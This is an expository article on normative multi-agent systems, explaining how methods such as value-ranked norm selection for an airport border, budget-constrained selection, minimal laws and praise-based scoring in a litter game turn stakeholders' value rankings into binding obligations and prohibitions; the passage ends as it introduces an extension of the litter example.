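# Choosing binding norms for agent societies from stakeholders' values and preferences

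## Norms, values and the step from a ranking to a rule

A multi-agent system is a group of software programs, called agents, that act independently in a shared environment. Examples are warehouse robots crossing one floor and the players and programs in an online game. The system is *normative* if its agents act under explicit rules about what they must, may and must not do. Each rule is a norm, and the norms in force form a norm system. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) gives a longer definition, agreed on by participants at a 2007 workshop, in which the system also has mechanisms for creating, communicating, changing and enforcing its norms, and for detecting violations.

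In the earliest work, the designer chose the norms, mostly to keep agents from interfering with each other. Newer methods start from stakeholders, the people or groups whose values or interests the norms should reflect, and compute a norm system from what they value. The input is usually a ranking or a set of weights, while the output must be binding norms. Getting from that input to binding norms takes more than computation, and the methods differ considerably in what they add and how explicit those additions are.

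### Why open systems need norms

A designer who writes every agent can build in the right behaviour, but this fails once many people contribute agents, as Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) explained in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, the usual starting point for work on designed norms. They described a project to fill a planned Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. No single programmer controls such a fleet, and nobody wants to reprogram all of it whenever a robot arrives or leaves. If the robots instead resolve each conflict as it comes up, either a central arbiter is overloaded with requests or the robots must negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed something in between, a *social law* that every robot follows, such as keeping to the right of the path so that no two robots meet head-on and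 none has to negotiate.

The choice of traffic law greatly affects how efficiently robots can travel. On a grid of n rows and n columns, the first law requires every robot to follow one fixed, snaking route through all the cells. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel around the entire grid, on the order of n² steps, to reach a nearby cell. The second law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the floor and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first. Robots can then plan routes close to the best available.

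Shoham and Tennenholtz credited earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz with making the idea explicit. In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz define a social law as a restriction that makes only some of an agent's physically possible actions legal in each situation. A law that is too loose lets agents ruin one another's plans, while one that is too strict leaves an agent no legal way to reach its goals. They call the search for a workable compromise the golden mean problem.

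These laws serve coordination and don't draw on anyone's moral values. They guarantee against collisions only if all the programmers obey. Tennenholtz (1998) himself later noted that some laws may not be rational to follow if a different designer builds each agent, which is normal in an *open* system. *Executable specification of open multi-agent systems*, by Artikis and Sergot, describes such systems as ones where parties with competing interests develop the agents, outsiders have no access to an agent's internal state, and members may depart from the specification by accident or on purpose. A regulator who can neither inspect nor rewrite the agents can still publish standards, watch what the agents visibly do, and respond. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) therefore treat norms as soft constraints, which agents can break and whose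 violations the system has to deal with.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

In its plainest written form a norm has a condition, a deontic operator and an action. "Deontic" means "concerning duty", and the operator is one of three words: obligatory, permitted or prohibited. A norm for the Stanford robots might read:

*If a robot is in a corridor (condition), it is obligatory (operator) for it to keep to the right (action).*

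Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, writes such norms as X(p | q), where X is O (obligatory), P (permitted) or F (forbidden), p is what the norm regulates and q is the condition. The corridor norm becomes O(keep right | in corridor). Practical systems often add a deadline and a sanction.

Any one of the operators is enough to define the other two. An action is obligatory if omitting it is a violation, and prohibited if doing it is a violation, so a prohibition on p is the same as an obligation to refrain from p:

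F p ↔ O ¬p

An action is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it:

P p ↔ ¬O ¬p

Under this definition, an action is permitted by default until a norm removes that permission. An explicit permission instead creates an exception to a norm that would otherwise apply. For example, a robot might have permission to use the left side of the corridor when a person is lying on the right. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the term "strong permission" for explicit permissions of this kind.

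All of these norms regulate behaviour, whereas constitutive norms define what something counts as. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an item without paying for it counts as stealing. A separate, regulative norm is needed to prohibit stealing. Constitutive norms matter for the question of who can make a norm.

### Selection, synthesis and emergence

A *norm selection* method is given a list of candidate norms and picks a subset to put in force. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, who review their own selection methods in *Value-aligned AI*, require the chosen norm system to be *sound*, meaning that no two of its norms exclude each other, as an obligation and a prohibition on the same action do, and no norm is made redundant by a more general one.

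*Norm synthesis* uses search, simulation or observation to construct norms, or to set numbers inside them such as a tax rate or a speed limit, rather than starting from a finished list. It can do this off-line, before the agents start running, or on-line, while they run.

In *emergence*, a norm arises without anyone choosing it. For example, if each robot dodges to whichever side worked last time, all of them may end up keeping right. Boella and colleagues (2008) call the study of such processes the interactionist view and contrast it with a legalistic view, in which norms come from the top down. They observe that emergent norms can hold without formal sanctions because the agents' goals happen to coincide or the agents share the same values, and that blame and exclusion often deal with the remaining cases. An emergent convention therefore comes with at least some compliance, whereas selected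 and synthesised norms reach the agents from outside, and a self-interested agent may have no reason of its own to follow them.

### How a norm serves a value

A *value system* is a set of values, such as safety or equality, together with a ranking or weighting of them. Serramia and colleagues take values to be moral objectives worth striving for, and note that societies share many values but rank them differently. A norm *promotes* a value that it serves and *demotes* one that it works against, and a single norm can do both. In an example from Serramia and colleagues, an obligation on senior officials to report their meetings promotes transparency but demotes security, so whether to adopt it depends on which value ranks higher. The *value alignment* of a norm or norm system measures how well it serves the value system as a whole, and each method defines this measure differently.

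Definitions of how a norm relates to a value fall into two families. The first looks at the action that the norm regulates. If somebody judges that reporting one's meetings is transparent, for example, the norm requiring it counts as promoting transparency. Serramia and colleagues take a similar approach. Their decision maker states directly, by a number or a label, how each norm bears on each value, and they say that their method should not be read as weighing the consequences of actions. The second family looks at outcomes. Montes and Sierra, in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, call their view of values consequentialist, and they judge a set of tax rules by what happens to a society of agents living under it.

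The two accounts can disagree about the same norm. Suppose officials respond to the reporting duty by moving their serious conversations outside official meetings. Reporting is still a transparent act, but the public now knows less than before. The outcome-based account can detect this loss if someone has a decent model of how officials will react, while the action-based account needs no such model but can't detect the loss.

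### From "better" to "forbidden"

Ranking one option above another does not make the lower-ranked option prohibited. For example, the staff of an office building might rank health and saving electricity above convenience, and therefore consider walking up one floor better than taking the lift. A member of staff can agree with the whole ranking and still take the lift without violating anything. A prohibition would class taking the lift as a violation, but the ranking only compares the two options and does not determine where violations begin.

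Forbidding everything except the top-ranked option would mechanically turn a ranking into a rule, but a very demanding one. If running up the stairs is healthier than walking up them, walking becomes an offence, and no action can be good to do but not wrong to omit. Using weights instead of ranks does not help much. If the stairs score 0.7 and the lift 0.4, someone still has to decide whether a difference of 0.3 creates a duty.

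A defender of norm selection can reply by proposing to rank norms instead of actions. The defender would list "riding one floor is prohibited" and "riding one floor is permitted" as candidates, work out which better serves the staff's values, and enact that one. This would produce a rule without having to derive a duty from a score.

This is partly right. A sensible lawmaker would compare life with a prohibition to life without it, and that is a better question than which action is nicer. But the result contains the word "prohibited" only because somebody wrote it into a candidate norm. Serramia and colleagues openly assume that the system designer acts as the policy maker and knows the domain well enough to define the candidates, their relations to one another and to the values, and the preferences among the values. Each candidate must already be acceptable when considered individually.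 The hard step is therefore deciding which rules are fit to impose, and whoever draws up the list of candidates does that before the method ranks them.

### Threshold, enforcement and authority

To produce binding norms, a method can add a threshold, a means of enforcement, an authority, or some combination of these, but none can substitute for another.

A **threshold** is a stated level of support, harm or benefit at which an action becomes obligatory or prohibited. The office might ban one-floor rides once two thirds of the staff favour a ban, or once the morning queue for the lift passes five minutes. The first threshold is based on support and the second on harm, so a building could meet one without meeting the other.

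Thresholds were there from the start, even in work that had nothing to do with values. Moses and Tennenholtz state a basic version of their golden mean problem with an "efficiency parameter", here written ε, between 0 and 1. From the set of all strategies that agents could physically follow, the designer must find a legal subset S̄ such that for every socially acceptable goal g there is some legal strategy s with

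u_g(s, σ) ≥ ε for every combination σ of legal strategies that the other agents might follow,

where u_g is the payoff to an agent pursuing g. In words, each agent must have at least one legal way of pursuing each acceptable goal that pays ε or more, whatever the others legally do. With ε at 0 any non-empty set of strategies will pass, and as ε rises fewer and fewer do. The mathematics takes ε as given. What counts as serving the agents well, they write, will depend on the application, which is to say that the designer decides.

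**Enforcement** settles how violations are handled, mainly through regimentation or sanctioning. *Regimentation* makes the violation impossible. For example, a station can have a barrier that opens only to a valid ticket, and the office can have a lift that refuses one-floor trips. *Sanctioning* leaves the agent free to violate the norm but attaches a consequence. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes the difference in terms of autonomy, which regimentation reduces and sanctions preserve, though a sanctioned agent loses resources. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a physical constraint can block a prohibited action but cannot easily make an autonomous agent perform an obligatory one. A barrier can keep people without tickets off the platform, for instance, but it can't make a buyer pay a bill.

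In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) distinguish enforcement by a single central enforcer, enforcement by some of the other agents, and self-enforcement. They also show how to write norms and their enforcement into a program. In their toy example, an agent called alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If she fails, and there is no emergency, the program creates a fine. A second norm then obliges another agent, bob, to apply the fine within two seconds or be removed from the system, so enforcement relies on a further norm that bob might also disobey.

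A fine also deters only under certain conditions. Some of the agent designs that Yan and colleagues review compare the expected utility of complying with a norm and violating it, given the loss from a violation and the chance of detection. If such an agent gains 5 units by breaking a norm and the fine is 20, the fine no longer deters it once the chance of detection falls below one in four, a threshold that a ranking of values does not provide.

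**Authority** determines who may decide. Andrighetto and colleagues report a distinction from the philosophical literature between norms that come from an authority, or from a body authorised to represent the group, and norms that rest on mutual beliefs about how to behave. This authority may be a legislature, a chosen leader or the operator of a platform. They also distinguish the power to bring about a normative result from permission to do so and from the physical ability to perform the act. Suppose a church instructs its priests not to marry a couple of mixed religion unless the couple promise to raise their children in the faith. A priest who marries them without the promise acts without permission and may face a penalty, but the couple are still married because he has the power to marry them. A layman may be able to perform the service perfectly, but he lacks that power, so the couple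 would not be married.

A program that prints "riding one floor is prohibited" is in the same position as the layman. Its output becomes a norm of the building only if a prior constitutive rule makes it count as one. For example, the tenants might have agreed to be bound by the output, or the lease might give the landlord the power to adopt it.

Boella and colleagues retell a case in their 2008 paper which suggests that controlling a system does not by itself give enough authority over its users. Sony intended the Sleeper, a monster in its online game EverQuest, to be unkillable. Close to 200 players from rival guilds joined forces and nearly killed it before Sony stepped in and rescued it. Sony ran the servers, so it had complete power to enforce its decisions, but the players trusted the company less afterwards, and the next day Sony let them win.

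## Border controls: choosing rules by the order of the values they serve

The most direct way to turn a ranking of values into a set of norms is to list candidate norms, note which values each one serves, and enact those that serve the top-ranked values. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) do this in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* for an airport border, where a country has to decide what travellers must do before they enter. The country ranks two values, free movement and safety, without having to say how much it prefers one to the other. With only seven candidate norms, the example is small enough to work through by hand.

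### The candidates and how they relate

| Norm | Content | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | Everyone may cross the border freely | Free movement |
| n2 | Everyone must show an identity document | Safety |
| n3 | Everyone must show a passport | Safety |
| n4 | Everyone must pass a security check | Safety |
| n5 | Everyone must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| n6 | Foreign travellers must fill in a customs form | Safety |
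| n7 | Local travellers must fill in a customs form | Safety |

The norms and the relations among them form a *norm net*. Two norms are *exclusive* if they cannot be in force together. Free crossing (n1) excludes all six obligations, because people who must do something first are not crossing freely. Two norms are *substitutable* if either would do, as with the identity document and the passport. One norm *generalises* another if it covers every case the other covers and more, as the form for everyone (n5) generalises the forms for foreigners and for locals. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) uses the same structure for a five-norm version of this border example.

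A sound norm system contains no two norms related in any of these ways. It also cannot contain all the direct special cases of a norm, since n6 and n7 together are equivalent to n5. The seven norms can form 2⁷ = 128 sets, of which 25 are sound, including the empty set. One sound set is free crossing on its own. Each of the other 24 has at most one document rule and at most one form rule, with or without the security check.

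The decision maker states only whether each norm promotes a value. For consistency, a general norm must promote every value that its special cases promote, and mutually exclusive norms may not promote the same value. The second condition matters when the list of safety checks gets long.

### Three steps from values to a norm system

The first step, *preference induction*, replaces each value with the set of norms that promote it. If free movement ranks above safety, the set {n1} ranks above {n2, n3, n4, n5, n6, n7}. This ranks only two of the 128 sets.

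The second step, *preference grounding*, turns that order of sets into an order of individual norms. It uses lex-cel (short for lexicographic excellence), a procedure that Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti published in 2019. Lex-cel sorts the sets into classes of equal rank, counts how many sets in each class contain a given norm, and compares the norms' counts from the top class down, as a dictionary orders words. In the airport example, the top class holds {n1}, which contains only free crossing, the second holds the set of six safety norms, and the bottom holds the 126 unranked sets. Each norm belongs to 64 of the 128 sets, so the counts are (1, 0, 63) for free crossing and (0, 1, 63) for each safety norm. Free crossing ranks first because its count in the top class is higher.

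Placing the 126 unranked sets at the bottom does not distort the result. Every norm's counts add up to 64, so two norms that agree on all the earlier counts must also agree on the last. Bernardi and colleagues chose lex-cel for four properties, including this one, and proved that no other procedure has all four. Another is neutrality, meaning that the options' names make no difference.

Lex-cel involves more comparisons when a norm promotes several values. Suppose one value ranks first and two others tie for second. A norm that promotes all three beats a norm that promotes only the first, because they tie on first-ranked values, and it promotes two second-ranked values while the other promotes none.

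The third step, *preference lifting*, turns the ranking of single norms into a ranking of norm systems. Serramia and colleagues designed the *anti-lex-cel* procedure for this step. It counts how many norms of each rank a system contains and again compares the counts starting with the highest rank. When free movement is ranked first, {n1} has the counts (1, 0), {n1, n2, n4} has (1, 2), and {n2, n4, n5} has (0, 3). Of these, {n1, n2, n4} ranks highest, but it is not sound because it combines free crossing with two obligations. The highest-ranked sound system is {n1}.

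Serramia and colleagues designed anti-lex-cel to satisfy two axioms. *Order dominance* requires that a single norm beat any set made up entirely of lower-ranked norms, however many there are. *Size dominance* requires that adding a norm to a system never make the system worse:

Ω ∪ {n} ⪰ Ω for every norm system Ω and every norm n.

Under anti-lex-cel a new norm in fact always makes a system strictly better, since one of the counts goes up.

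### The integer program

The number of sets doubles with each candidate, so nobody could write out the whole ranking for a few hundred norms. Serramia and colleagues avoid this with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take only whole values. Here each variable xᵢ is 1 if norm nᵢ is in force and 0 if it is not. A norm of the lowest rank gets a weight of 1. A norm of any higher rank gets 1 plus the total weight of all the norms below it. The six safety norms together weigh 6, so free crossing weighs 7, and the task is to

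maximise 7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

while keeping the system sound:

- x₁ + xᵢ ≤ 1 for each i from 2 to 7 (free crossing excludes every obligation)
- x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 (one document is enough)
- x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 and x₅ + x₇ ≤ 1 (no general norm next to its special case)
- x₆ + x₇ ≤ 1 (not both special cases).

Free crossing alone scores 7, while the safety norms can score at most 3 within these limits. The 2020 paper proves that the program always finds a system at the top of the ranking of sound systems, so the solver does not need to compute the ranking.

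The 7 is the smallest whole number that lets one higher norm outweigh all six lower norms together. It does not measure how much anyone cares about free movement. Such weights grow quickly. With four ranks of ten norms each, one norm in the top rank weighs 1,331 times as much as one in the bottom rank.

### What each order of values selects

| Order of values | Objective | Best sound system | Score |
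|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement first | 7x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ | Free crossing alone | 7 |
| Safety first | x₁ + 2(x₂ + … + x₇) | Three obligations | 6 |
| Tie | x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ | Three obligations | 3 |

The three obligations are to show a document, pass the security check and fill in a customs form. Serramia and colleagues list two winning systems for the last two rows, which differ only in whether the document is an identity document or a passport. In both, everyone fills in the form. However, their constraints allow six winning systems, because requiring the form from everyone, only from foreigners or only from locals carries the same weight, and the program can select any of the three. A border that singles out foreigners therefore ties with one that treats all travellers alike, although most governments would care which they got. The 2017 version gave general norms extra credit for covering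 more cases, which would have favoured the form for everyone, but the 2020 method has no such term.

It is also odd that safety gets three norms and free movement only one when neither value ranks above the other. This happens because the list holds more compatible norms for safety. If the person who drew up the list had included only one obligation, the two values would have had the same number of norms. Rules already in force can have a similar effect. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues let the authority treat existing norms as fixed constraints, and a fixed norm that excludes free crossing would decide the outcome before the authority considered the values.

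### The utility method and what was wrong with it

The 2020 method replaced an earlier one by much the same group, described in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018). In the earlier method, each value's utility is the sum of the utilities of the values immediately below it, plus a small amount of its own. The decision maker rates each norm's effect on each value from −1 (totally demotes it) to 1 (totally promotes it). A norm's utility is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the utility of the value concerned, and a norm system's utility is the sum of the utilities of its norms.

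In the 2020 paper's example of the flaw, safety has a utility of 1 and free movement has a utility of 2. Free crossing then scores 2 and each safety norm scores 1. Three safety norms together score 3, so the utility method selects them even though the country ranks free movement first. According to the paper, adding up utilities favours whichever value has many norms supporting it. In their later reflection on the two methods, Serramia and colleagues attribute the problem to "mediocre norms", which do nothing for or against the most preferred values but add a little utility elsewhere, and together outscore a better norm once there are enough of them. Order dominance fixes this by giving free crossing a weight of 7, which no number of safety norms from the list can match.

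The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method because it ignores demotion, which the older method counts and the 2020 method leaves for future work. The 2018 paper rates free crossing at −1 for safety and each obligation at −1 for free movement. With those ratings and the same utilities, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each obligation scores 1 − 2 = −1, so free crossing wins. The criticism of the older method does hold for norms that are neutral towards the top value, since these lose no points on it.

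A stronger objection is that two runs of the 2018 formula could produce opposite border rules from the same order of values. The small amount that each value adds is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each value to avoid ties. If e₁ is the number for free movement and e₂ the number for safety, then without demotion free crossing scores e₁ + e₂ and three safety norms score 3e₂. Free crossing therefore wins only if e₁ is more than twice e₂, which happens a quarter of the time if every number is equally likely.

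### Can a solver handle a real list?

Selecting the largest conflict-free set of norms is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof takes a well-known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected, and treats each point as a norm and each connection as an exclusivity relation. Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to typical cases, so Serramia and colleagues timed a commercial solver on 27,000 randomly generated norm nets, using an ordinary desktop processor. The nets had about 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms, and they varied in the number of exclusivity relations, the shape of the generalisation hierarchy and the budget for putting norms in force. The hardest cases at each size took about 1.6, 7 and 280 seconds. Exclusivity relations slowed the solver down, while generalisations sped it up, because choosing a general norm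 removes its special cases from consideration.

None of those runs involved values. A second set did, with one value for every 33 norms and no generalisations, which was the hardest structure in the first set. These are the median times in seconds:

| How norms relate to values | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199.39 |
| Random links | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227.27 |
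| 20% of norms serve the most preferred values, 80% the least | 1.67 | 6.37 | 190.91 |
| 80% serve the most preferred values, 20% the least | 1.68 | 6.28 | 221.99 |

Random links to values added about 14 per cent to the solving time for the largest nets and next to nothing for the smallest. When most norms served unpopular values, the solver handled the largest nets slightly faster than with no values at all, because it could discard those norms early. Serramia and colleagues mention Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for public consultation on laws, which had gathered 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017. That is well within the solver's range, so computation is not the obstacle. But the experiments measured only speed, and nobody checked whether people would endorse the norms the solver chose.

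The French example also shows that the method relies on the authority of an elected government and legislature. Serramia and colleagues offer their program as decision support for a government, and suggest that the order of values could come from its election manifesto. The solver would produce a norm system, which the National Assembly would still have to pass.

### The same mathematics for students and football players

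Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, generalised the method to any problem of choosing a set of elements by their features. For example, a head teacher might admit students under a policy that gives priority to certain neighbourhoods, a coach might pick players, or a funder might choose projects. The input is a set of elements, a set of features, a ranking of the features, a function that specifies which features each element has, and a *feasibility function* that accepts or rejects each possible set. In the airport case, the elements are norms, the features are values, and a set is feasible if it is sound.

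The solution is a feasible set that dominates all the others. Adding another member, or exchanging any member for a more preferred one, would make the set infeasible. The 2021 paper also gives a set of axioms, proves that only anti-lex-cel satisfies them, and shows how the procedure generalises earlier results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences.

The mathematics treats obligations like anything else that might be selected, such as goalkeepers or pupils. A school with a hundred places should normally fill them, because an empty place helps no one. But a country has no quota of obligations to fill, and leaving one out gives travellers a little more freedom. Anti-lex-cel counts permissions and obligations alike, although adding a permission gives people more options and adding an obligation gives them fewer.

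### Enacting everything that fits

Size dominance shows the effect of the missing threshold. Suppose safety ranks first and someone adds three more candidates to the list: a fingerprint scan, a short interview and a search of every bag. If all three promote safety and none is redundant, the program enacts all of them, whether each prevents one incident a week or one a century. It has no point at which safety is sufficient or inconvenience is too great.

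Serramia and colleagues would answer that every candidate rule is beneficial by assumption, so it makes sense to adopt as many as possible. That would be fine if benefits and burdens simply added up, but often they don't. Ten five-minute checks may each be reasonable, but together they take fifty minutes and people miss their flights. There is also less left for each new check to catch. Someone can therefore approve every rule separately and still end up with a norm system that nobody would have approved as a whole.

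The 2020 method has no good way to prevent this. The checks can't be declared exclusive, because exclusive norms cannot promote the same value and these all promote safety. Declaring them substitutable would stop the pile-up, but it would be false, since a fingerprint scan and a bag search do different jobs. The 2021 feasibility function is more flexible. It could reject any set of checks that takes longer than twenty minutes, but someone would have to choose that limit, and the ranking of values doesn't help with the choice.

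The ranking also doesn't record how strongly people prefer one value to another. A country that barely prefers free movement gets the same open border as one that would give up almost any amount of safety for it, and adding fifty safety norms to the list would not change the result. The authors argue that people find it hard to put numbers on such preferences and introduce errors and biases when they try. That is a fair point, and the 2018 utilities didn't measure strength of preference either, since a formula produced them from the order of values and some random numbers. The thesis *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) adds labels for how much a norm promotes or demotes a value, but not for how strongly people hold one value above another. It again uses anti-lex-cel for the last step, and anti-lex-cel on its own rewards an additional norm of any rank. A separate method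 in the thesis, which scores actions by praise and blame, deals with good acts that should not become duties.

### A budget as a brake

The 2017 formulation did have a brake, which the 2020 method dropped. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues gave each norm a cost and the authority a budget b that the total cost may not exceed. Cost also counts against a norm in the objective, alongside its *representation power*, a measure of how many candidates it covers, and its support for values. Each of the three has a weight (w_c, w_r and w_v). It follows that adding a compatible norm n to a system that already has at least one norm raises the score only if

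w_r · r(n)/R + w_v · u(n)/V > w_c · c(n)/b,

where r(n) is the norm's representation power, u(n) its support for values and c(n) its cost, while R and V are constants that put the terms on a common scale. This is a real threshold, and a rule that brings too little benefit for its cost stays out.

In the five-norm border example, the budget is 5, free crossing costs nothing, and a form for local travellers costs 2. This older net allows both together. Values have no weight yet, and representation and cost are weighted equally. Adding the form to free crossing gains 0.1 for representation but loses 0.2 for cost, so the form is left out. If the budget rises to 10, the loss falls to 0.1 and the options with and without the form tie. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues report that the solver then includes a form, either for locals or for visitors. Travellers would have a new duty because the authority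 had more money, even though nobody's opinion of forms had changed.

Costs can include social and political consequences as well as enforcement, provided that someone puts a number on them. One variant raises the cost of free crossing to 6, because an unchecked border could cause trouble with neighbouring countries. This exceeds the budget of 5, so the solver selects passport registration instead. The hours that travellers spend in queues could also be included, but only if the authority chooses to count them. The budget makes the threshold explicit but gives no reason for its level, and it most naturally measures what the authority can afford rather than what it may fairly demand of people.

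### Restricting agents as little as possible

The opposite presumption is that every restriction needs a reason. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) starts from it for situations where all agents act once and at the same time. The designer begins with a set of prohibited outcomes, and a law is a set of banned actions, with all other actions allowed. A law is *useful* if no prohibited outcome can occur while everyone obeys it, and *minimal* if lifting any of its bans would remove that guarantee.

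In their example, three factories, a, b and c, must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish survive if at most two factories dump on the same day. A cautious law assigns each factory its own day, which takes six bans. Three bans are enough if a is banned on day 1, b on day 2 and c on day 3. At most two factories can then dump on any day, and each has two days to choose from. This law is minimal because removing any ban would let all three factories dump on the same day.

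Shi and Naumov also define a weaker standard. A law is *gap-free* if, whenever a prohibited outcome occurs, at least one agent is responsible because it either broke the law or passed up a lawful action that would have prevented the outcome as long as the others obeyed. Banning only factory a from dumping on day 1 meets this standard. Factories b and c can each keep the fish alive by dumping on day 1, whatever the other does. If the fish die on day 2 or 3, b and c could each have prevented it, and if the fish die on day 1, factory a broke the law. This standard leaves the factories more room to coordinate among themselves, but the fish can die even if every factory obeys the law.

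Checking that a law is useful or minimal is fast. A designer can reach a minimal law by starting with a useful one and lifting bans one at a time, keeping only those that are needed. Some methods similarly remove unnecessary rules while the agents are running. Finding the law with the fewest bans overall is much harder. Shi and Naumov show that it amounts to a known NP-hard problem about networks, in which each action is a point, each prohibited outcome links the actions that make it up, and the law must include at least one point from every link. An efficient algorithm can guarantee a law with at most k times as many bans as necessary, where k is the number of agents. Improving on k by any fixed margin is also NP-hard, if a widely used conjecture in complexity theory holds. For gap-free laws with three or more agents, the corresponding limit is k − 1. A factor of three may be tolerable for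 three factories, but with thousands of agents the guarantee is too loose to be much use.

In the 2020 method, free crossing is one of seven candidates and must be selected. Shi and Naumov's approach would make it the default at the airport when there is no law, so any restriction would need a justification. Suppose the authority prohibits only one outcome, that an unidentified person enters the country. A ban on crossing without a document prevents this, so the security check and the customs form are unnecessary, however much they promote safety. The check is needed if the authority also prohibits unscreened luggage on the far side of the border, and the form is needed only if someone can name an outcome that it prevents.

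There is still a threshold, though. In the river example, it combines a fact about fish, the limit of two factories a day, with a decision that dead fish are unacceptable. Shi and Naumov take the prohibited outcomes as given and leave the agents' own interests out of the model. People who rank safety first could still disagree about which outcomes to prohibit, and a country that prohibited every conceivable risk would again have a very long queue.

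## Clearing litter: when a praiseworthy action becomes a duty

The airport method starts with only a statement that a norm promotes a value. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) start with how good or bad it is to do the action a norm regulates. From this they compute how strongly the norm promotes or demotes each value, so their method can account for a norm's drawbacks as well as its benefits. It also has to handle actions that are good to do but that nobody has a duty to do, such as, arguably, picking up other people's litter.

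### Praise for doing and praise for not doing

The running example is the *public civility game*, in which agents travel between two points and find litter on the way. An agent can kick litter out of its path or carry it to a bin. It can also clear litter it sees elsewhere. The game involves two values, civility and timeliness, with civility ranked first.

Each value v has two *judgement functions*, which give numbers between −1 and 1. The first, α⁺ᵥ(a), measures how praiseworthy it is to perform action a as far as v is concerned. The second, α⁻ᵥ(a), measures how praiseworthy it is to skip a. Negative numbers stand for blame. These are the paper's judgements for the game:

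| Action | Civility, perform | Civility, skip | Timeliness, perform | Timeliness, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear litter in one's way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clear all litter in sight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Kicking is quick, but the rubbish may spill, block someone else's path or hurt them.

The functions must satisfy one condition, α⁺ᵥ(a) · α⁻ᵥ(a) ≤ 0, so doing and skipping an action cannot both be praiseworthy, or both blameworthy, under the same value. Otherwise the functions are independent, so skipping a good action need not be bad. In the first row, for example, clearing litter earns 0.8 for civility, while leaving it earns 0 because, according to the paper, the litter does not belong to the agent.

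### From praise to a score

A *promotion function* π(v, n) turns these judgements into the degree to which norm n promotes value v. Serramia and colleagues propose a linear one:

- an obligation to do a promotes v by (α⁺ᵥ(a) − α⁻ᵥ(a)) / 2
- a permission to do a promotes v by ε · (α⁺ᵥ(a) − α⁻ᵥ(a)) / 2
- a prohibition on a promotes v by (α⁻ᵥ(a) − α⁺ᵥ(a)) / 2.

The decision maker chooses the permission factor ε, which lies between 0 and 1. At 0, permitting an action does not promote a value at all, while at 1 it promotes the value as much as requiring the action would.

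The ranking of values enters through *relevance*, a number r(v) for each value. The lowest rank gets 1, and each higher rank gets 1 plus the relevances of all the ranks below it, so successive ranks get 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Timeliness therefore has a relevance of 1 and civility has 2. The alignment score of a norm system Ω adds up each norm's promotion of each value, weighted by relevance:

va(Ω) = Σₙ Σᵥ π(v, n) · r(v), for n in Ω and v among the values.

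The paper lists three candidate norms and sets ε to 1, so as not to favour obligations over permissions:

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to clear litter in one's way | (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 | (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Obligation to clear all litter in sight | (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Permission to kick litter aside | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 |

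The permission is incompatible with both obligations, and the wider obligation makes the narrower one redundant, so at most one of the three can be in force. An integer program like the one for the airport then selects the norm with the highest score, which requires agents to clear the litter in their way.

In this method, adding a norm with a negative score makes any system worse, so the solver leaves it out. This excludes a duty that loses more in timeliness than it gains in civility, without anyone having to set a budget. Under the airport method, by contrast, adding a norm is always an improvement.

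The result depends on the relevances, however, and the order of the values does not determine them. Serramia and colleagues say that there is no universal relevance function and offer theirs as an example. Repeating the calculation with other relevances gives these scores:

| Relevance of civility and timeliness | Must clear own way | Must clear all | May kick | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 1 | May kick |
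| 1 and 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | No duty |
| 2 and 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | Must clear own way |
| 4 and 1 | 1.1 | 1 | −3 | Must clear own way |
| 8 and 1 | 2.7 | 3 | −7 | Must clear all |

The last row could come about by accident. Suppose the community also cares about privacy and quiet, and ranks them one after the other between civility and timeliness. Although neither has anything to do with litter, adding them raises civility's relevance from 2 to 8 under the paper's formula, and agents now have to clear every piece of litter they can see.

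### A permission that cannot win

The paper's list has no norm that simply permits agents to clear the litter in their way. This section extends the example by adding one, so the results below are not in the paper.

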